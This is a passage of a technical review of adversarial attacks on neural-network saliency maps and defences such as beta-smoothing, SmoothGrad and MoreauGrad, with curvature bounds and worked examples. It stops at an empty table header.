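- Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data before propagating a signal backwards

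The attack was run on 100 randomly selected images for each method. In each run, two photographs were chosen at random. The target map was computed from one, and the other was altered to reproduce it. In the main illustration, a photograph of a dog is altered so that its saliency map matches that of a cat photograph.

Every altered image kept its predicted class. The median distance between the vectors of class probabilities before and after the alteration was around 0.001 for all six methods. No single probability can change by more than this distance, so in a typical run no class's probability changed by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

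However, when a network is almost certain of its answer, the scores fed into softmax can shift considerably without much effect on the probabilities. In their tests of other networks, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also held the scores roughly constant, which is a stricter requirement.

They show the similarity of the maps in box plots but don't give the values. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, by mean squared error, Pearson correlation and SSIM. They also inspected the results by eye and put all the runs online. The most persuasive example is a map that spells out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. An unaltered photograph of a dog would not have legible text in its map, whereas two photographs of centred objects might have somewhat similar maps before any manipulation.

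The attack on the input gradient worked about equally well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is thinner. The only explanation method attacked there was layer-wise relevance propagation, on a VGG-16 trained to about 92 per cent accuracy, and the paper shows two example images.

All of these are convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2017, and the attacker had full access to their weights. The result is strong within those limits because the attack succeeded on explanation methods that compute their scores in quite different ways. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the curvature of the network's output surface and show that smoothing the map after training makes the attack harder.

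### The spatial frequency of the changes

The two-term loss does not favour fine speckle over a gentle change in lighting. Measuring the spectrum of δ would show whether the changes have high spatial frequency, but there appears to be no published spectrum of δ for any attack on saliency maps. Neither Dombrowski and colleagues nor Ghorbani and colleagues report one. Muzellec and colleagues measured the spectra of saliency maps, not of δ.

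The attack needs high function frequency because the gradient must change direction sharply over a short step. For a single wave sin(w·x), the shortest step that reverses the gradient runs along w, so δ has the same spatial pattern as w. Uniform brightening is enough if w is uniform across the image, as in the mean-brightness model. If the network's highest-frequency waves have speckled patterns, the most efficient δ is speckled too. Input gradients of convolutional networks contain a lot of high spatial frequency, so a speckled δ is a reasonable guess.

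Random noise is the only case where the spectrum is known without measuring it. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it has on average equal power at every spatial frequency, and three quarters of those frequencies are in the upper half of the range horizontally, vertically or both. The random baseline used by Ghorbani and colleagues therefore consisted mostly of fairly high frequencies, and it scrambled the pixel rankings. But nobody tested the low and high frequencies of the noise separately, so it isn't known which of them scrambled the rankings.

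Researchers have studied attacks on predictions more thoroughly, but their results differ on which frequencies the attacks change. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), several attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. But the paper divides each change by the image's own strength at that frequency, and photographs are weak at high frequencies, so an attack that changed all frequencies equally would look high-frequency. A change of 1 counts as 1 per cent where the image has a strength of 100, but as 200 per cent where it has a strength of 0.5.

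*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequencies at which an attack does damage depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both low and high frequencies did damage. On Tiny ImageNet, the damage came mainly from low frequencies. The paper explains this by saying that an attacker with access to the weights finds whichever frequency band the network is sensitive to, which fits the reasoning about w above.

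An attack on a network's prediction doesn't need high spatial frequencies either. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) confined attacks to low frequencies and found that ImageNet networks with defences were roughly as vulnerable to them as networks without any. Against the defended networks, the low-frequency attacks were also faster to compute and transferred better between networks. A defence that only removes fine speckle would presumably also fail against a low-frequency attack on saliency maps, if such an attack exists.

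The search method also affects which frequencies are changed. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares attacks that adjust pixels directly with one that adjusts the compressed code of a generative model. The changes from the compressed-code attack had most of their power near zero frequency, while those from the pixel-based attacks spread into higher frequencies. Dombrowski and colleagues adjust pixels directly, so their changes probably also spread into higher frequencies. Their runs are online, so a Fourier transform of the differences between original and altered images could test this for VGG-16.

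### Newer models and other kinds of data

One recent attack does control the spectrum of its changes, though on sound instead of images. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked classifiers that detect AI-generated music. A loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in pitch inaudible, so they calculated this hearing threshold for every recording and used a loss that penalises any part of δ above it. A second term in the loss pushes the new map away from the old one, which makes the attack untargeted, and a third discourages a change of label. The attack preserves the label but not necessarily the network's confidence.

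Kitłowski and colleagues tested 100 recordings on three networks, using Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. On PESQ, an automatic measure of sound quality that runs up to 4.5, the altered recordings had median scores between 3.77 and 4.43. An ordinary attack that did not account for human hearing scored about 2.8. The easiest recordings to attack were dense rock and electronic music with a lot of high-frequency energy, and the hardest were sparse classical and acoustic pieces with frequent silences. The researchers suggest that changes are easier to hide in busy recordings. They did not use human listeners. They also rank the networks by vulnerability without tabulating how much the maps changed, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

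Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The attack targets a heatmap of how closely each patch of the image matches a phrase, rather than a gradient map. CLIP produces this heatmap in a single forward pass. In one example, the attack moved the heatmap away from a bench while the model still recognised the bench.

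The average changes are smaller than those in the examples. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. On ImageNet the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, so 62 to 71 per cent of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, 84 to 93 per cent stayed the same.

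The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. On ImageNet, the largest change in any class probability averaged at most 0.004. But ordinary attacks run for comparison in the same paper flipped the prediction with changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a small change in probability doesn't guarantee that the prediction didn't change. In a test of the loss's components, the version without the term that steers the heatmap had the lowest overlap, 0.72 against 0.79 for the full loss. By the paper's definition, lower overlap means that the heatmap changed more, which contradicts the conclusion in the accompanying text.

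These attacks all need the model's gradients, but *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes one that needs only its predictions and saliency maps. The method finds the network's second most likely class for the original photograph, takes an image that the network confidently assigns to that class, and picks out the pixel values that matter most in it. It then blends those values faintly into the photograph, in a single step with no search. The table gives results for gradient saliency maps on ImageNet, with a blending weight of 6 per cent and the top fifth of the positively scored values. The change in the map is the total absolute difference between the original and altered image's maps, divided by the total of the original map.

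| Network | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Confidence change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69% | 58% | 3.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 85% | 49% | 2.1 points |

On ResNet-18, random noise alone produced most of the effect. The attack added considerably more on the vision transformer, and Pesce and colleagues conclude that the transformer's explanations are more vulnerable.

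Mehrpanah and colleagues found the reverse. They searched for the small change to the image that turns the map's direction furthest, subtracting a penalty for any change in the output. A score of 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal. ResNet-50 scored 0.61 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.11, which would correspond to turns of about 36 and 6 degrees if the output stayed constant. The log-probability shortcut can't explain the gap, because it weakens the attack mainly on ResNet-50, whose only source of curvature is its final softmax, while ViT-B/16 also has softmax functions in its attention layers.

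The two studies measure different things. If every value in a map doubles, Pesce and colleagues count a 100 per cent change, while Mehrpanah and colleagues count none. Pesce and colleagues also used networks already trained on ImageNet, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their own on the much smaller Imagenette dataset and gave their transformer ReLU activations instead of the usual GELU. The audio results don't support either side, since both the most fragile and the most resistant of the three networks rely on attention.

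## How curvature limits the change in an explanation

The second derivatives of the network's output limit how fast the input gradient can change, so they also limit how much a small change to the image can alter a gradient saliency map. This limit holds whatever search method an attacker uses.

### The Hessian times the distance

Imagine moving an image along a path from x to x + δ. At each point, the Hessian H gives the rate at which the gradient h changes in every direction. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total:

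h(x + δ) − h(x) = ∫ H dx

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derive a bound from this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They measure the size of the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm never exceeds H* on a path of length L, then

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ H* · L

For a straight path, L is ‖δ‖, the size of the change to the image. The bound doesn't require the output to stay constant, so it also covers attacks that let the output change slightly.

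In the two-pixel model with the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x), the second derivative peaks at 100,000, and the x-gradient goes from +10 to −10 over a step of π/10,000. The bound on this change is 100,000 × 0.000314 = 31.4. The true change is only 20 because the second derivative rises from zero to its peak and falls back during the step, while the bound uses the peak value throughout. Over a step of two grey levels, the bound grows to 784, but the gradient changes by only 19.9 because the ripple keeps reversing it and the reversals cancel. The bound is informative only for steps that are short compared with the ripple's wavelength.

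The inequality also gives a lower bound on curvature. If an attack changes the gradient by an amount D with a step of size ‖δ‖, the Hessian norm must be at least D/‖δ‖ somewhere on the line between the two images. In the sine example, D/‖δ‖ is about 64,000. A successful attack with a tiny δ therefore proves that there are large second derivatives, even if the bound is loose.

### Turning along a surface of equal output

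Doubling a class score doubles its gradient and its Hessian but leaves the heatmap looking the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) therefore study the normalised gradient n = ∇g/‖∇g‖, which always has length 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that n changes by 2 sin(α/2) when the gradient turns through an angle α. The change therefore cannot exceed 2.

With only two pixels, every image is a point on a plane, and images with the same output form curves, like contour lines on a map. With d pixels, they form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Moving along this surface leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular (normal) to it. An attacker who holds the output constant must stay on the surface, and can change the heatmap's pattern only where the surface bends.

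Curvature is how much the normal turns per unit of distance. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has zero curvature. A surface can bend differently in different directions, as a saddle does from front to back and from side to side. At each point, d − 1 perpendicular directions describe the bending completely, and the curvatures in those directions are the principal curvatures. The principal curvature with the largest absolute value, λ_max, sets the fastest rate at which the normal can turn.

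The 2019 theorem applies to a network with softplus activations. For two images p and q on the same surface of equal output, it gives

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route from p to q that stays on the surface. λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the region, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. Within the region, the surface must form a single connected piece and the gradient's length must never fall below some positive number c.

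The proof first bounds the Hessian norm by βC̃, where C̃ depends only on the weights. Up to sign, the principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the gradient's length. That length is at least c, so |λ_max| is at most βC̃/c, and C equals C̃/c. The last step adds up how much the normal turns along the shortest route. Because the eigenvalues are divided by the gradient's length, the heatmap can be unstable where the gradient is very short, even if the Hessian is small.

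The sine example shows why the choice of distance matters. Its contour lines are waves of the form y = constant − 0.001 sin(10,000x), with a peak curvature of 100,000. The original and manipulated images are 0.000314 apart in a straight line but 0.0020 apart along the contour, which dips steeply between them. The theorem's bound is then about 204, which is uninformative because the change can't exceed 2. The true change is 1.99, a turn of 169 degrees. The simpler bound is tighter, but dividing 31.4 by the gradient's length at the two images, 10.05, gives 3.1, which is still above 2. Dombrowski and colleagues highlight the gap between straight-line and contour distance because it means that nearly identical images can be far apart on the surface and have very different maps.

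An attack can change a saliency map even when the model's surfaces of constant output are flat. In the mean-brightness model sin(300m), the images with a given output form flat, parallel sheets, so every principal curvature is zero. The slight brightening that reverses this model's map moves a zero-output image to the next zero-output sheet. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover this case because the two sheets are not connected, but the path bound covers it because the straight line between them passes through large second derivatives. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the Hessian and the second fundamental form (the matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures) as equivalent up to normalisation. That is true for movement within one sheet, but an attack on the gradient always needs a large Hessian relative to the gradient, even when the surface is flat.

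Both bounds also assume that the image moves in the worst possible direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's decision boundaries, the surfaces where two class scores are equal, near 50 test images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundaries curved much more along the directions in which they lay closest to the image than along random directions. If surfaces of equal output behave similarly, random noise moves an image mostly in fairly flat directions, which would help explain why noise disturbs saliency maps less than a deliberate search does.

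### A limit from the weights

The network's weights give an upper limit on the Hessian norm that holds for every possible image, which is useful because nobody can check every image individually. For a single unit with weights w, the Hessian norm is at most s₂‖w‖², where s₂ is the largest second derivative of the activation function. The gradient map of a one-unit model therefore changes by at most s₂‖w‖²‖δ‖ when the input changes by δ.

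Bhusal and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for Integrated Gradients with baseline x′:

(s₁‖w‖ + ½ s₂‖w‖²‖x − x′‖) · ‖δ‖

where s₁ is the largest slope of the activation function. The term with s₁ arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel values, so the map changes with the pixels even when the gradient is constant. The factor of ½ arises because points on the path from the baseline move, on average, only half as far as the image itself.

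For a fully connected network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues proves that

‖H‖ ≤ Σ_m (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) · s₁^(L+m−2) · s₂

with m running from 1 to L. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes. Only the slopes depend on the image, so differentiating the gradient again gives one term for each layer m, in which that layer's slope becomes a second derivative. The term also includes the rate at which the input to layer m changes with the image, and this rate is another product of the weights up to layer m. That is why the norms of the first m layers are squared. Singla and Feizi (2020) write the exact Hessian as a similar sum over layers in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, and can compute it for a given image by a method much like backpropagation.

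For softplus, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is β/4. The 2019 proof leaves out the factor of ¼, so its limit is four times as high.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to compare the limit with the truth:

g(x) = a((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + a((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

Here a is softplus, and pixel values are measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. Both weight matrices have a Frobenius norm of √2. The output has no activation function, as is usual for a class score, so the m = 2 term is zero. The limit is then 2 × √2 × β/4, or about 0.71β.

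| | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on Hessian norm | 0.71 | 71 |
| Largest actual Hessian norm | 0.35 | 35 |
| Limit on map change, step of 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.71 |
| Largest actual map change, step of 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Limit on map change, step of 0.1 | 0.071 | 7.1 |
| Largest actual map change, step of 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.3 |

The limit on how much the map can change is nearly three times too high for short steps. At β = 100 and a step of 0.1, the limit is useless because it is above 1.41, and no step can change this network's gradient by more than that.

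β has no meaning apart from the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with one β can be rewritten with another and still give identical outputs. The example network with β = 100 is the same function as one with β = 1, first-layer weights 100 times larger and last-layer weights 100 times smaller. The limit is also the same for both versions, as it should be. A lower β therefore reduces curvature only if the weights don't grow to compensate. When they trained networks from scratch with different values of β, the sizes of the weights stayed similar, so in practice this compensation did not happen.

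### The ReLU kink as a limit of softplus

As β grows, the bend in softplus near zero sharpens into ReLU's corner. The slope climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4/β, which is 4.4 at β = 1 and 0.044 at β = 100. Over the same range of β, the peak of the second derivative rises from 0.25 to 25. The area under the second derivative stays at 1 because the slope always rises from 0 to 1. In the limit, the second derivative becomes a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and narrow spike with area 1.

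These spikes appear as sharp creases on a surface of equal output. Dombrowski and colleagues plot the contours of a two-layer network with 50 hidden units and random weights. With ReLU, the contours are straight segments that meet at corners, and replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) rounds those corners. The curvature is infinite at a corner, so the 2019 theorem gives no finite limit on how much the explanation can change for the ReLU networks that the attack targeted.

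The integral of the Hessian still works, because integrating over a spike gives a finite jump. In the example network with ReLU in place of softplus, keep pixel 1 at 0.007 and darken pixel 2 from 0.0075 to −0.0075, a change of just under four grey levels. At the start only the first hidden unit is active, and the gradient is (0.71, 0.71). Along the way the second unit switches on and then the first switches off, leaving a gradient of (0.71, −0.71). The output is 0.0103 at both ends, and the gradient has turned by 90 degrees. (A heatmap of absolute values would look the same at both ends. Taking absolute values can hide a change in the gradient but never enlarge it, so the bounds apply to those heatmaps too.)

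If both pixel values were ten times smaller, an attack a tenth of the size would produce the same turn. No limit proportional to distance can therefore hold for ReLU networks. Dombrowski and colleagues instead count the kinks on a path of constant output. If P is the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices and the path crosses N kinks, their theorem says that

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² ≤ N · P²

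In the example, P is 2 and N is 2, so the change is at most 2.83. The actual change is 1.41.

The theorem is much less useful for larger networks. The paper also proves that the gradient's length never exceeds P, as long as no activation slope exceeds 1. Two gradients therefore can't differ by more than 2P, however many kinks lie between them. The kink-counting limit of P√N is no better than this once the path crosses four kinks, and in a network with many thousands of ReLUs, a path may well cross more than four.

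They conclude that smaller weights certifiably make explanations of ReLU networks more robust. That holds for the absolute size of the change, but not necessarily for the heatmap's pattern. Halving the last layer's weights halves both P and every gradient, so the same input change alters the normalised map exactly as much as before.

Max-pooling also adds kinks wherever the two largest values in a window are equal. Replacing the activation functions with softplus doesn't remove these kinks, so a network like VGG-16 still isn't smooth.

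### How loose the bounds are

Multiplying norms gives a bound for the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and every unit sits where its activation bends most sharply. These conditions rarely coincide in a deep network. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes such layer-by-layer products as conservative, particularly for deep networks.

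The limit can be far larger than the measured Hessian norm. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues has six layers of weights and softplus activations with β = 10. Its average weight norm per layer is 30, and its average Hessian norm is about 504. Setting all six weight norms to 30 in the formula gives a limit of roughly 5 × 10¹⁶, about 10¹⁴ times the measured average. The comparison is rough because the norms vary between layers, the formula assumes fully connected layers, and the Hessian norm at the worst image would be larger than the average, but these differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

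The Frobenius version of the limit is even looser for convolutional layers, because it grows with the size of the image even if the kernel stays the same. When a convolution over a 224 × 224 image is written as a fully connected layer, the kernel's weights repeat at about 50,000 positions, so the layer's Frobenius norm is about 224 times the kernel's.

Newer methods reduce the gap. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the operator norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. For the two-pixel network, their formula lowers the limit from 0.71β to 0.35β, while the true maximum rate of change is 0.25β. They build up the limit one layer at a time. If a function f follows a function g, and Lip stands for the fastest rate at which a function can change, their rule is

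Lip(∇(f∘g)) ≤ Lip(∇g) · Lip(f) + Lip(∇f) · Lip(g)²

They also show how to find Lip for a deep stack of layers without simply multiplying their individual rates, since that product can grow quickly with depth.

They also improve the limits by fixing one end of the comparison at a particular image. For the function tanh, the steepest slope between any two points approaches 1, but between x = 2 and any other point it is less than 0.582. Fixing one end made the curvature limits considerably tighter on networks of various depths trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. This approach also suits saliency maps better, because a user wants to know how stable the map is for the image in front of them. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. Their limit first uses the slopes and curvatures at the image itself,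 and becomes looser when they replace each with its worst value anywhere.

Even so, large gaps remain between the limit and the measured curvature on current kinds of model. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) examined a normalisation step and the small network after it in a pretrained model with attention layers. The product-of-norms limit was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature in the samples. Sampling can miss the true peak, so the real gap may be smaller.

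These limits correctly show that β and the weights influence the Hessian, but they are less useful for certifying a particular heatmap, because two networks with the same limit can differ greatly in how stable their maps are.

### High curvature doesn't guarantee a chosen map

All of these results are upper limits. Low curvature relative to the gradient's length prevents a small step from changing the map much, but high curvature doesn't mean that an attacker can produce any map they like. In the two-pixel network with softplus, let u and v be the activation slopes of the two hidden units, each between 0 and 1. The gradient is then

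((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2)

The first entry is always positive and at least as large as the second in absolute value, so no change to the image can make pixel 2 look more important than pixel 1, or make brightening pixel 1 appear to lower the score. This holds however large β is, even though the curvature grows without limit as β increases.

A targeted attack works only if the gradient turns towards the chosen map, and λ_max measures only how fast the gradient can turn in its fastest direction. A network with many units and varied weights has more possible gradients, but none of the theorems proves that these include every map, or that an image that produces the chosen map lies close to the original. The evidence for this comes from experiments, such as the attacks on VGG-16. Dombrowski and colleagues accordingly call large curvature an important cause of the weakness, but not the only one.

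The theorems also cover only some kinds of map. Dombrowski and colleagues prove their result for the gradient and leave propagation-based methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, to future work. For maps that show a transformer's attention weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the limit on how far the map can change depends on how unevenly the attention layer can spread its weights, and that reducing curvature doesn't in general tighten this limit.

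## Smoothing the explanation after training

Low curvature limits how much a small change to an image can alter its saliency map, so a map computed from a smoother version of the network should be harder to manipulate. Post-hoc smoothing applies this idea without retraining. The original network still makes the predictions, and the smoother version is used only to compute the map.

### β-smoothing

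Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which computes the map on a copy of the trained network that has the same weights but uses softplus in place of every ReLU. They recommend a β of around 1. Their attack also uses a softplus copy, but raises β from 10 to 100 to keep the copy close to the real network. Their upper bound on the Hessian norm is proportional to β, so it is a hundred times lower at β = 1 than at β = 100. β-smoothing also works for layer-wise relevance propagation and the other maps they attacked, by applying each method's usual rules to the copy.

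The theorem about surfaces of equal output doesn't quite cover this use, because it compares two images to which the copy gives the same output. An attacker holds the real network's output constant, but the copy's output may still change. The simpler bound, the Hessian norm times the distance, still applies because it doesn't require a constant output.

### Why softplus acts like added noise

β-smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1. Averaging this step over noise gives the probability that the unit's noisy input is positive, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with density

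p_β(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

then that probability is exactly the slope of softplus with parameter β. For a one-layer network ReLU(w·x), the theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues reads

E[∇ReLU(w·(x − ε))] = ∇softplus_{β/‖w‖}(w·x)

The logistic curve closely resembles a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.74/β, so a unit with softplus parameter β gives nearly the same map as SmoothGrad with σ = 1.74/(β‖w‖). The formula includes ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, because the weights multiply the pixel noise before it reaches the unit.

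The table shows how close the match is for the three-pixel model ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.21). It gives the score of pixel 1 before and after the small darkening that switches the unit off.

| Map | Original image | Pixel 1 darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.054 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.54 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

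For this unit, β = 1 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of more than half the pixel range. For a unit with weights ten times as large, it would be equivalent to a tenth as much noise. The same β therefore smooths different units over very different ranges of pixel values.

The theorem is slightly inexact because its proof assumes that adding independent logistic noise to each pixel produces logistic noise along w. This is true only if a single pixel has a non-zero weight. With many pixels, the combined noise is closer to normal, but this changes the unit's slope by at most about 0.02.

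Depth matters more, because the two methods' calculations differ as soon as there is a second layer. SmoothGrad passes noisy values through the whole network and averages at the end, while in β-smoothing each unit in effect averages over its own noise and passes only the average to the next layer. Dombrowski and colleagues restrict the theorem to one layer, but report that in deeper networks both methods produce similar-looking maps with much less noise than the input gradient.

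### The sine example after smoothing

The two-pixel model y + 0.001 sin(10,000x) has no ReLUs to replace, so only noise can smooth it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0003 shrinks the unwanted x-gradient to about 0.011 times its original size. At x = 0, this changes the map from (10, 1) to (0.11, 1). At the manipulated input, x = π/10,000, it changes the map from (−10, 1) to (−0.11, 1). Smoothing therefore reduces the angle between the two inputs' maps from 169 degrees to 13 degrees.

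An attacker who knows about the smoothing can't turn the map any further, because the smoothed x-gradient never exceeds 0.11 in size for any x. Smoothing also reduces the largest second derivative from 100,000 to about 1,100.

### Attacks on smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues computed smoothed maps for real photographs that an attacker had manipulated to distort the ordinary map. As they lowered β, the smoothed maps moved away from the attacker's target and again resembled the original maps. This worked for all six saliency methods they had attacked. Raising the noise level in SmoothGrad, with ten noisy copies per image, had the same effect.

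Recovering a map in this way is a fairly easy test, because the attacker didn't know that the user would smooth it. The researchers therefore attacked the smoothed maps directly, with 100 targeted attacks on each kind (using β = 0.8 for β-smoothing). The resulting maps mostly resembled their targets less than the unsmoothed ones did, by squared error, correlation and SSIM. The changes to the photographs were about as visible as before, or more so. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave similar protection.

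Smoothing made attacks less successful but did not rule them out. The results appear as scatter plots without averages, and in some runs smoothing did not help. For five of the six methods, the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for at most 500 steps, whereas attacks on the unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500 steps in five of six cases. Attacks on smoother maps may need fewer steps, but a longer search might have come closer to the target. This doubt doesn't apply to SmoothGrad, where the attacks ran for the full 1,500 steps and took larger steps than those on the unsmoothed maps.

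### Computing cost and sampling error

β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as the plain input gradient. SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. Recent work still uses such numbers: *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages about 50 copies, with σ at 5 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients multiplies the two costs. With 50 noisy copies and the 200 path steps that Myana and colleagues use, one map takes 10,000 gradient evaluations.

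Fifty copies can also be too few. In the sine example with σ = 0.0003, the x-gradient at a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 50 copies reduces this to about 1, so the computed score for x is 0.11 ± 1, while the true score for y is 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. The ripple is an extreme case, but the error always decreases with only the square root of the number of copies.

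*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which avoids much of this sampling. SmoothDiff breaks the average gradient down across the network and smooths only at the non-linearities, much as β-smoothing does. It is more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad.

### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, replace the average with a minimisation. For a class score g and a constant ρ, they define a smoother function called the Moreau envelope:

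g_ρ(x) = min over z of [ g(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2ρ) ]

The saliency map is the gradient of g_ρ, which equals (x − z*)/ρ, where z* is the minimizing image. It is also the network's ordinary gradient at z*, if the network is differentiable there. For a single ReLU, the jump in slope from 0 to 1 becomes a straight ramp of width ρ.

The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the second derivatives of g are never below −λ in any direction, and that ρ is less than 1/λ. A change of size ‖δ‖ to the image then changes the map by at most

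‖δ‖ / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ)

The best choice, ρ = 1/(2λ), gives a limit of 2λ‖δ‖. This is useful for a function with sharp upward bends, such as a single ReLU, whose λ is zero. It doesn't help in the sine example, where λ is 100,000 and the plain gradient already has a limit half as large.

Deep ReLU networks usually have downward kinks too, because later layers subtract some units' outputs. No finite λ exists for networks with these kinks. Zhang and Farnia suggest adding Gaussian noise first. If the network's gradient is never longer than L, noise with standard deviation σ gives a λ of L/σ, so the best limit on the change is 2L‖δ‖/σ. But Gaussian averaging alone limits the change to about 0.8L‖δ‖/σ, so MoreauGrad has the weaker guarantee here.

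Both limits are far too loose for photographs. Two SmoothGrad maps can never differ by more than 2L, so at σ = 0.1 the SmoothGrad limit is informative only when ‖δ‖ is below 0.25. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by one grey level gives a ‖δ‖ of 1.5.

MoreauGrad did better in experiments than this suggests. On CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, its maps changed less under attack than those from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The experiments used a ResNet-18 with softplus activations for the two smaller datasets and an EfficientNet for ImageNet.

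### A map of a different network

The main objection to post-hoc smoothing is still that a map computed with different activation functions may not explain the original network. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern about the 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, and proposed comparing the smoothed and original maps on unmanipulated images. The reviewer later praised the researchers' answers.

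After pixel 1 darkens in the three-pixel model, the real unit is off and its gradient is zero, but the smoothed map gives pixel 1 a score of 1.49. The map would mislead a developer trying to find out why the unit produces no output.

The paper's supplement compares softplus maps with the ReLU map, much as the reviewer wanted. The match is worst at the low values of β that β-smoothing needs, where gradient maps also start to look more like those from layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation. For DenseNet-121, the softplus maps no longer resembled the ReLU map when β was below 30, so a β-smoothed map of that network is unlikely to look much like its input gradient.

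The objection applies less strongly to SmoothGrad. It averages gradients from the real network, so the map accurately describes the network's average behaviour around the image. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with enough samples, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred version of the network's output. The paper also points out that this gradient may not closely match the original one.

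The average covers a large region around the input. At σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of a 224 × 224 colour photograph lies at a distance of about 39 from the original, roughly 25 times as far as a copy with every value changed by one grey level. This helps explain why small manipulations barely affect the average. It also means the map reflects the network's behaviour on visibly grainy pictures, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

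Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. In the sine example, the smoothed map better shows which pixel matters. But a model without the ripple has the map (0, 1), almost the same as the smoothed (0.11, 1), so a developer checking whether the model's gradient is fragile couldn't use the smoothed map to tell the two models apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting a heatmap with its assumptions, which for a smoothed map would include β or σ.

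In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) similarly distinguish debugging a misclassification, which calls for fidelity to the original gradient, from discovering general patterns in data, which calls for stability. They prove that the expected distance between the SmoothGrad map and the input gradient is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of pixel values and Λ depends on the weights. This upper bound doesn't prove that the distance grows with σ, but it did in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

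In return, they gained stability across networks. They trained networks on separate parts of ImageNet and found that SmoothGrad maps of the same photograph agreed better between networks than input gradients did. They state that this doesn't imply robustness to manipulated inputs.

The NeurIPS reviewer also asked how smoothed maps perform when pixels are removed in order of importance. Myana and colleagues ran related tests on SmoothGrad with newer networks. They measured stability by making 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recording the largest change in its map. In each cell below, the first number is for SmoothGrad and the second is for Integrated Gradients.

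| Network | Largest map change | Largest relative change | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
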